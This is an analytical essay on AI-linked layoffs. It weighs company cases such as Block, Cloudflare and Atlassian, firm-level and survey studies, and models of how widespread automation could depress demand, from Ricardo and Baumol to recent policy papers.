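Pinterest had been hiring quickly until shortly before it cut staff. Its full-time staff grew from 4,666 at the end of 2024 (Techyes, *Pinterest layoffs cuts 15 percent ai transformation*, 2026) to 5,205 by September 2025 (PPC Land, 2026). Cutting 15 percent of those 5,205 would leave about 4,400, only 5 percent fewer than at the end of 2024. The lasting reduction may be even smaller, because Pinterest also planned to put resources into AI-focused roles (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Pinterest cracks down on dissent, fires engineers for an internal layoff tool*, 2026).

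### Companies that grew and still cut

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, made by far the deepest cut. In February 2026, it told investors it was cutting its staff from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000, and that its engineers were shipping over 40 percent more code per person than in September. Even on the generous assumption that everyone at the company was producing 40 percent more, Block could have cut only 29 percent of its staff with no growth, or 11 percent with 24 percent growth.

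A limit on sales therefore can't fully account for a cut of over 40 percent. Block's head, Jack Dorsey, said the tools were improving faster every week, so the company may have cut staff ahead of gains it expected. But Onomiblock's *Block Earnings Jump as Square Eyes AI-Driven Growth* (2026) quotes a post in which Dorsey also admitted that "we over-hired during COVID". Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) added that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged.

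Block's business has held up so far. Third-quarter gross profit rose by 22 percent and revenue by about 10 percent (24/7 Wall St., *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026*, 2026), and the company raised its forecast for the year (Shaju and Srivastava, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, 2026). However, much of the growth came from consumer lending, which needs more capital but not necessarily many more people. By mid-March, Block had rehired only about four of the people it dismissed, one of whom said the company had blamed a clerical error, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026).

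Block cut its headcount by 40 percent, but its spending on product development was down only 11 percent in the third quarter, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). If the development teams also shrank by 40 percent, spending per remaining person rose by 48 percent. Higher pay and AI bills could explain such a rise, or Block may have cut a smaller share of its developers than of its other staff.

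Cloudflare, which helps websites run quickly and resist attacks, is the hardest case for the argument. Cloudflare (2026) reported revenue growth of 34 percent on the day it announced the layoffs, which ITPro's *‘Today’s actions are not a cost-cutting exercise’* put at around 20 percent of the workforce. In *Building for the future*, its founders, Prince and Zatlyn, told staff that the layoffs were "not a cost-cutting exercise" and that the company's use of AI had risen by more than 600 percent in three months. But that figure measures how much AI the staff use, and they could use seven times as much without even doubling their output.

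By the third quarter, Cloudflare's sales growth had reached 39 percent, its fastest in nearly four years, according to MarketWatch's *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge* (2026). A company growing that fast seems unlikely to have run out of market. It did have a reason to save money, whatever its founders told staff, because it had an operating loss of $62 million in the quarter before the cuts.

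Mike Cannon-Brookes, chief executive of the work-planning software company Atlassian, had publicly rejected the argument. In October 2025, he said that creating technology was "not output-bound" and that the company would employ more engineers in five years, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026). Five months later he cut 10 percent of the staff, after the shares had lost more than half their value since January. His five-year forecast could still prove right. In the memo, Atlassian (2026) said the cuts would "self-fund" investment in AI and sales, though it accepted that AI reduces the number of roles needed in some areas. Bloomberg's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) also mentioned an industry-wide slowdown since the pandemic.

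Anthropic fits the argument better. Its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August, and in September it announced plans to triple its staff outside the United States. Even if everyone there had become four times as productive, as its researchers later judged themselves to be, a fivefold rise in sales would have required 25 percent more people. But Anthropic was a young company with plenty of investors' money and would probably have hired many people anyway.

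### Studies that follow many firms

Studies with larger samples avoid the problem of looking only at companies in the news. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, followed 868 French firms that had not adopted AI by 2017. Over the next three years, 232 adopted it and 636 did not. They compared how each group changed between 2014 and 2022, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for industry-wide changes. After adoption, the adopters' staff and sales were each about 5 percent higher than if they had followed the same path as the other firms.

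Aghion and colleagues take this to mean that the productivity gains let firms grow enough to outweigh any jobs that AI replaced. That may be so, but sales and staff rose by the same percentage, so sales per worker didn't measurably change. Output per worker could still have risen if the firms cut their prices. The argument is about firms whose productivity outruns their sales, which these firms, on average, don't seem to have been.

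In the occupations that AI seemed most able to replace, employment rose at firms that used AI in production or computer security and fell slightly at firms that used it for administration. This makes sense if demand matters, because a factory with lower costs can sell more goods, but a firm that processes invoices faster doesn't receive more of them. However, these results predate generative AI, and the gains from today's tools could be much larger.

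Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, separate AI's effect on an occupation from its effect on the whole firm. They used résumés from 2010 to 2023 to find out which firms employed people to build AI systems and what those systems did. They then compared the systems with the tasks in each occupation.

An occupation's share of the firm's staff depended on how exposed its tasks were to AI on average and how unevenly that exposure was spread. If AI can do a quarter of every task in one job, and all of one task out of four in another, the average exposure is the same. But in the second job, people can spend the time they save on the other three tasks. A one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure reduced an occupation's share by about 14 percent, while a similar rise in unevenness increased it by 8 percent.

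Firms that used more AI also grew faster, which raised employment in all their occupations. Hampole and colleagues found little overall effect on jobs. The most exposed occupations even slightly increased their share of total employment, because they were concentrated at the firms that were growing. Of these studies, this one comes closest to supporting the argument, since the economists found both the loss of work and the growth that can offset it. But that growth followed from using AI, and they didn't compare firms that had gained equally from AI but faced different markets.

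### Why growing firms may be the ones that adopt AI

Firms that are already growing have more money to spend on AI and more work for it to do. This alone could make AI appear to increase employment.

Suppose AI has no effect on jobs, and half of all firms are increasing their headcount by 10 percent while the other half aren't growing. If 60 percent of the growing firms adopt AI and 20 percent of the others do, adopters' headcount grows by 7.5 percent on average and non-adopters' by 3.3 percent. The gap is about four points, which is most of what the French study found.

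The French economists controlled for lasting differences between firms, such as size. They couldn't control for a surge in orders that began around the time a firm bought AI, and they list this among the study's limitations. The adopters were already larger, employing 108 people on average compared with 35 at the other firms.

Hampole and colleagues tried to solve the problem using the movement of workers between companies. When a company builds up a large AI staff, some of those people will end up at the firms that usually hire from it, whether or not those firms are growing. The estimated effect of AI on growth was larger with this method, so selection may not explain all of it. The method assumes that firms that usually hire from companies with large AI staffs weren't about to grow for other reasons, which is doubtful for a firm that recruits mainly from a booming industry.

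Selection is less of a concern in Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot, which used contract dates that firms had already set. That study found less hiring for technical jobs, while the two studies more prone to selection found more jobs or no clear loss. But the studies also covered different technologies and periods, which could also explain the difference.

### What finance chiefs expect

Another approach is to ask the people who set the budgets. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, first published as a working paper in March 2026, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 US finance executives near the end of 2025. The executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs. Half said it would not replace any roles at their company.

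Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to cut their headcount by 0.7 percent, while smaller firms expected a tiny increase. The survey's figures imply that AI would raise revenue per employee by 2.4 percent at the large firms and 1.6 percent at the small ones. Together, these changes would raise total revenue by about 1.7 percent in both groups. So the large firms expected to need fewer people because each person would bring in more revenue, not because they expected weaker sales.

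The headcount arithmetic should work that way, but it leaves out the market's own growth because the executives were asked only about AI's effects.

The gains were also very small. A firm whose productivity rises by 2 percent can usually absorb this through ordinary growth or attrition, so differences between markets would be hard to detect. Baslandze and colleagues found that productivity gains were associated mainly with new products and better ways of reaching customers, and that cutting labour costs mattered somewhat more at large firms. People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in which more than 90 percent of firms reported no measurable effect on employment.

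Executives answered the American survey before the layoffs at Block, Atlassian and Cloudflare, and before most firms had much experience with coding agents, so their forecasts may already be too low. The forecasts are still a useful corrective to the layoff announcements because they come from ordinary firms as well as those that made the news.

### Developers and young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records from ADP, which runs payroll for many US businesses. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022. There was no similar fall among older developers.

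The economists then compared young workers in different occupations at the same firm in the same month. Employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed jobs. If higher interest rates had led a firm to hire fewer people in every job, this comparison would remove the effect. The result also held when they left out technology firms, which had done much of the overhiring.

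Critics have focused on the timing. The decline began soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when few firms could have been using it for serious work. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates that March, and advertisements for programming jobs were already falling. Higher interest rates could easily hurt programmers more than other staff at the same firm, because a firm can postpone investing in new software but not daily work such as answering the phone.

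A change in US tax law also made developers more expensive. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for software development over five years. A start-up that spent its entire $1 million of revenue on developers could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 even though it had made no profit. Congress restored the full deduction for domestic work in July 2025.

Only young developers lost out, although interest rates and taxes affect the cost of experienced ones too. A hiring freeze would produce this pattern. Suppose a firm has ten developers of each age from 22 to 25. If it hires nobody for a year and nobody leaves, ten of them turn 26, so the young group shrinks by a quarter and the older group grows by ten. The freeze could have any cause, as long as it applies to programmers more than to other staff.

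The Copilot study is the best reason to think AI explains at least some of the decline. Interest rates didn't depend on when a company's GitHub contract came up for review, so they can't explain why the adopters hired fewer junior engineers. AI therefore quite likely played a role, but we can't tell from the study how much of the fall since 2022 came from AI and how much from the end of the boom.

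The effect is hard to find across the wider workforce. Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab reported in 2025 that the mix of US occupations had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. Total hours at US software publishers also barely fell in 2025, so young developers may have lost work mainly to older ones.

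Interest rates are a weaker explanation for the layoffs of 2026, because the Federal Reserve's main rate had fallen from above 5 percent in 2023 to below 4 percent by the end of 2025. Overhiring is still a plausible explanation at companies that never fully reversed it, such as Block, but less so at Pinterest, which had expanded again in 2025.

### Whether demand growth separates the firms that cut

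None of this evidence shows that the growth of a firm's market determines whether it cuts staff or hires. The Stanford study can't test the idea, because comparing workers within the same firm removes differences in how fast firms are growing. The French and American studies come closer, but they compare firms by how much AI they use, not by how fast their markets are growing. Cloudflare and Block show that fast growth doesn't prevent deep cuts. But they are only two companies, and neither has published a productivity gain for its whole staff.

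Existing data would allow a reasonable first test. Raymond and Dillon could group the companies in their Copilot study by how fast analysts in 2022 expected their industries to grow. If the argument is right, hiring should have fallen most after the contract review in the industries with the lowest growth forecasts. Most of the jobs in that study are development work, so a similar study of customer support would be a fairer test.

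## Accounting for many firms cutting at once

Comparing industries by their growth forecasts assumes that firms can't affect their market's growth. That is reasonable for a single firm. If a bakery with five bakers dismisses two of them, it loses at most two households as customers. But if every employer in town dismisses two fifths of its staff, two in five of the bakery's working customers lose their pay, and its sales forecast no longer holds.

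Economists call the loop from wages to spending and back to firms the circular flow of income. In an interview with Imas and Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put wages at roughly 60 percent of the economy. In the headcount equation, the loop affects m, how much sales would have grown at the old price. One firm can take m as given, but all firms together partly determine it.

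### How one firm's saving costs the others

*The AI Layoff Trap* models this loop for a single industry. Suppose ten identical firms each employ 100 people at $100,000 a year. Their 1,000 employees spend half their pay, or $50 million, on the firms' products, and other customers spend $60 million. Each firm therefore takes in $11 million and makes a $1 million profit after paying its staff.

AI can now do a $100,000 employee's work for $30,000, so replacing one employee saves $70,000. The employee recovers 30 percent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits. Half of the remaining $70,000 would have been spent on the ten firms' products, so the industry loses $35,000 in sales. (The paper uses the same proportions as an illustration.) The firm that replaced the employee loses only a tenth of that, or $3,500, and its nine rivals lose the rest.

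Some jobs are harder to automate than others. Suppose the yearly cost of fitting AI into a job rises evenly from zero for the easiest job to $100,000 for the hardest. Each firm replaces people until that cost reaches $66,500, which is its saving per job minus its own lost sales. By then it has replaced 66.5 percent of its staff. If the ten firms decided together, they would subtract the full $35,000 in sales that each job cut costs them as a group, and they would stop at 35 percent.

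In general, if s is the saving per job, ℓ the industry's lost sales per job, N the number of firms and k the difference in fitting cost between the hardest and easiest jobs, the gap between what firms do separately and what would suit them jointly is

ℓ(1 − 1/N) ÷ k

The table shows one firm's yearly profit.

| | Other nine replace 35% | Other nine replace 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm replaces 35% | $1.61 million | $0.62 million |
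| This firm replaces 66.5% | $2.11 million | $1.12 million |

The firm earns about half a million dollars more by replacing more people, whatever the others do. All ten firms reason the same way, so each ends up with $1.12 million instead of the $1.61 million it could have had if all of them had held back. Knowing this doesn't help, because a firm that holds back alone does worst of all.

The firms are still better off than before AI, because each job replaced saves more than the industry loses in sales as a result. If AI cost $80,000 per job, the saving would be only $20,000. The firms would then earn the most together by replacing nobody, but each would replace 16.5 percent of its staff, and its profit would fall from $1 million to $0.62 million.

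More capable AI widens the gap. Suppose each AI system produces 20 percent more than the person it replaces. The Red Queen effect then gives each firm a further reason to automate, and each replaces about 79 percent of its staff. The best joint figure stays at 35 percent, because customers' total spending depends on their incomes and not on how much the firms produce. (The model's measure of income and profit leaves out what customers gain from lower prices.)

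### How far the model's assumptions matter

The result depends heavily on how much income displaced workers recover. If they recovered all of it, the gap would vanish. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, because most of the extra spending would go to their rivals.

The model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent a fifth, each firm would still replace 65.7 percent of its staff, because most of that spending would go to rivals too. But total sales would fall by less, since owners would buy the industry's products with up to $14,000 of the $70,000 saved on each job.

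The simplification to a single industry is more doubtful. *The AI Layoff Trap* treats it as a cautious choice, because layoffs in other industries would also reduce spending on the ten firms' products. They would, but owners in those industries would also spend some of their larger profits on the same products. Leaving out the rest of the economy could therefore understate or overstate the problem.

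In the model, automation can raise or lower profits across an industry, whereas a cheaper way of working would normally raise them. The ten firms end up with less profit than they started with if AI saves less than $66,500 per job, and slightly more if it saves $70,000. Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would therefore be evidence for the model, although rising profits wouldn't refute it. The paper acknowledges that AI has not yet displaced enough people for a fall in profits to show up.

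### What happens to the money firms save

The $70,000 that a firm saves on each job it cuts is still somebody's income. Competition may force the firm to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices, leaving them more to spend on other things. Otherwise the money goes to the owners, new investment or higher pay for the remaining staff. Spending may therefore move to other products instead of disappearing.

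Imas assumes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. If $70,000 moves from workers to owners, spending from that money falls from $63,000 to $14,000. If the firm instead cuts its prices and its customers are mostly workers, spending hardly falls.

In Imas's extreme case, wages drop from 60 to 5 percent of income, prices fall by 30 percent and nobody invests the money they don't spend. Output falls by 48 percent, even though the economy could produce far more than before. Under the same assumptions about prices and investment, output shrinks even if wages drop only to just below about 57 percent of income.

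So the outcome depends heavily on investment. If owners put their unspent income into data centres, the people who build and equip them earn it. But in the extreme case, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to prevent a slump. Imas thinks AI is more likely to slow growth by weakening demand than to shrink the economy, because wages probably won't fall as far as they do in the extreme case and people keep finding new things to buy.

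In the interview, Patel found it hard to imagine that owners with such capable AI wouldn't want to build more data centres. The argument is good while investment in AI is booming, but weaker if the boom ends before dismissed workers have found new jobs. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute points out that hopes for AI have also raised share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend more. That extra spending would disappear if share prices fell.

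### The old dispute over machinery

Aurareturn's argument is at least two centuries old. In a chapter he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, David Ricardo considered what would happen if better machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings while demand only doubled. By the headcount arithmetic, half of them would lose their jobs. Ricardo had long believed that their employers would use the freed money to hire people to make something else, but in the new chapter he admitted he had been wrong.

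His example is a capitalist who has £13,000 a year to spend on wages and makes a profit of £2,000. One year, half the workers build a machine instead of producing food and other necessities. The capitalist ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000 profit, he has £5,500 left for wages, 58 percent less than before. His profit is the same, so he has no reason to object.

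The workers in this example lose their jobs because their employer has less to pay them with, not because customers have stopped buying. Ricardo also thought the harm would usually be temporary, because cheaper goods would let owners save more and eventually use those savings to hire people. He opposed discouraging machinery because owners would respond by taking their capital abroad, where it would employ nobody at home.

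Marx later gave the name "compensation theory" to the view that markets create enough new work to replace what machines remove. *Technological Change and Employment* (Piva and Vivarelli, 2017) describes five ways this could happen and the objections to each.

| How jobs could return | Main objection |
|---|---|
| People build the new machines | A machine pays only if building it takes less labour than it saves |
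| Lower costs reduce prices, so customers buy more | Dismissed workers buy less, and firms with few rivals may keep the saving |
| Owners invest their extra profits | They may wait, or invest in more labour-saving machines |
| Unemployment pushes wages down, so firms hire more | Lower wages also reduce spending |
| Workers get a share of the gains and spend it | They may lack the bargaining power to get one |

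Malthus, Sismondi and Mill all pointed out that dismissed workers buy less, so lower prices first have to make up for that lost spending. *The AI Layoff Trap* adds an explanation of why firms would still cut staff even if they all foresaw this loss.

Piva and Vivarelli also looked at industries in 11 European countries between 1998 and 2011. More research and development went with higher employment, but only in medium- and high-technology industries, while more investment in buildings and equipment went with lower employment. They suggest that research mostly led to new products, while new equipment often replaced labour. An earlier survey by Vivarelli, *Innovation and Employment*, concluded that some compensation always takes place, but nobody can assume in advance that it will be complete. That seems right, so history alone isn't enough to predict AI's effect on employment.

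### Why workers move to slow-improving sectors

William Baumol argued in 1967 that labour would move out of industries where productivity rises quickly and into those where it hardly rises. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 50 making goods and 50 caring for others, and each produces one unit. Customers always want one unit of goods with each unit of care. If goods workers become twice as productive, about 33 of them can make 67 units of goods, while the other 67 workers provide 67 units of care. Customers get a third more of both, and about 17 workers have moved from goods to care.

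If goods were a good substitute for care, people would buy mostly the cheaper goods, and workers could move the other way. Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, worked out when each happens. Employment in the slow-improving sector grows faster than employment in the fast-improving one by

(1 − ε)(γ_fast − γ_slow)

Here γ is each sector's productivity growth, and ε measures how readily customers switch between the two products when their relative price changes. If productivity grows by 4 percent a year in manufacturing and 1 percent in care, and ε is 0.5, employment grows 1.5 percentage points a year faster in care than in manufacturing. If ε is 2, employment in care grows 3 percentage points a year slower.

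This is an economy-wide counterpart to inelastic demand within one market. A firm can need fewer people even when the economy as a whole needs just as many. But Ngai and Pissarides assume that everyone has work and can change sectors freely, so their model can explain where the jobs go but not whether a dismissed programmer can get one of them.

Farming is the best historical example. It employed 80 to 90 percent of American workers in the eighteenth century and now employs less than 2 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). Real income per worker has risen about 25-fold, and labour still receives roughly two thirds of national income. The essay argues that workers should hope AI will be far better than people at the work it takes over, because only then will prices fall a lot. The ten firms illustrate the danger of AI that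 is barely cheaper than the people it replaces.

The pattern may not continue, though. Trammell told Patel that as machines improved in the past, people found many new machine-made things to buy and still spent very little on singers. Trammell expects something similar with AI. If so, the money people save may go to more automated products instead of to nurses and teachers. Baumol's argument also assumes that some sector remains hard to automate. If AI and robots could do care work too, workers would have to find another such sector.

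### How speed and policy affect the outcome

Suppose 2 percent of workers lose their jobs to machines each year, and each takes six months to find another. At any time, 1 percent of the workforce is unemployed for this reason. If firms make five years' worth of cuts in one year, the figure rises to 5 percent, and probably higher because more people are competing for the same openings. Those who find work may also earn less. Imas told Patel that telephone companies took about 20 years to automate their operators' jobs, and that many operators still ended up in worse-paid work. Imas also worries that slow job losses might not alarm governments enough to make them help, as a sudden jump in unemployment probably would.

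*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) uses a model in which policy can determine whether automation leads to a slump or a boom. In the paper's example, automation raises the share of income going to owners of capital from 40 to 43 percent and allows the economy to produce 10 percent more in the long run. If the central bank keeps inflation-adjusted interest rates unchanged, workers' spending falls, firms invest too little and output ends up 7 percent lower. If it sets rates to keep everyone employed, output eventually rises by the full 10 percent. These figures only illustrate the model, and Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump.

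Keeping everyone employed may be difficult. At first, firms may want all the workers only if pay falls relative to prices. Employers seldom cut pay, so prices have to rise instead, and the central bank faces higher inflation. Later, workers may spend so little that full employment requires interest rates below zero, which the central bank can't easily set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore favour adding employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, which make workers cheaper to employ and support their incomes.

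*The AI Layoff Trap* instead recommends a tax on automation. For the ten firms, a tax of $31,500 on each job they automate would cover the sales their rivals lose, and each would stop at 35 percent. A subsidy of the same amount for each job they keep would give them the same incentive, but the government would have to fund it. A universal basic income would support spending, but it wouldn't change how many people each firm replaces, because the firm would receive the same extra sales however many it replaced.

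Advertising depends on the same loop, because advertisers pay for ads out of what they expect consumers to spend. If layoffs at other firms reduce a company's sales by 5 percent and it still spends the same share of sales on ads, its ad budget also falls by 5 percent. When many advertisers cut back, an advertising business such as Meta earns less for each ad, although its users may write as many posts as before. It still needs people to review those posts, but an engineer's improvements to the ad system bring in less money. Meta's own 8,000 layoffs are far too few to have this effect, but similar cuts across the economy could reduce the most its ad business can earn. The size of that reduction depends partly on how many other employers cut staff and how quickly the people they lay off find work that pays as well.
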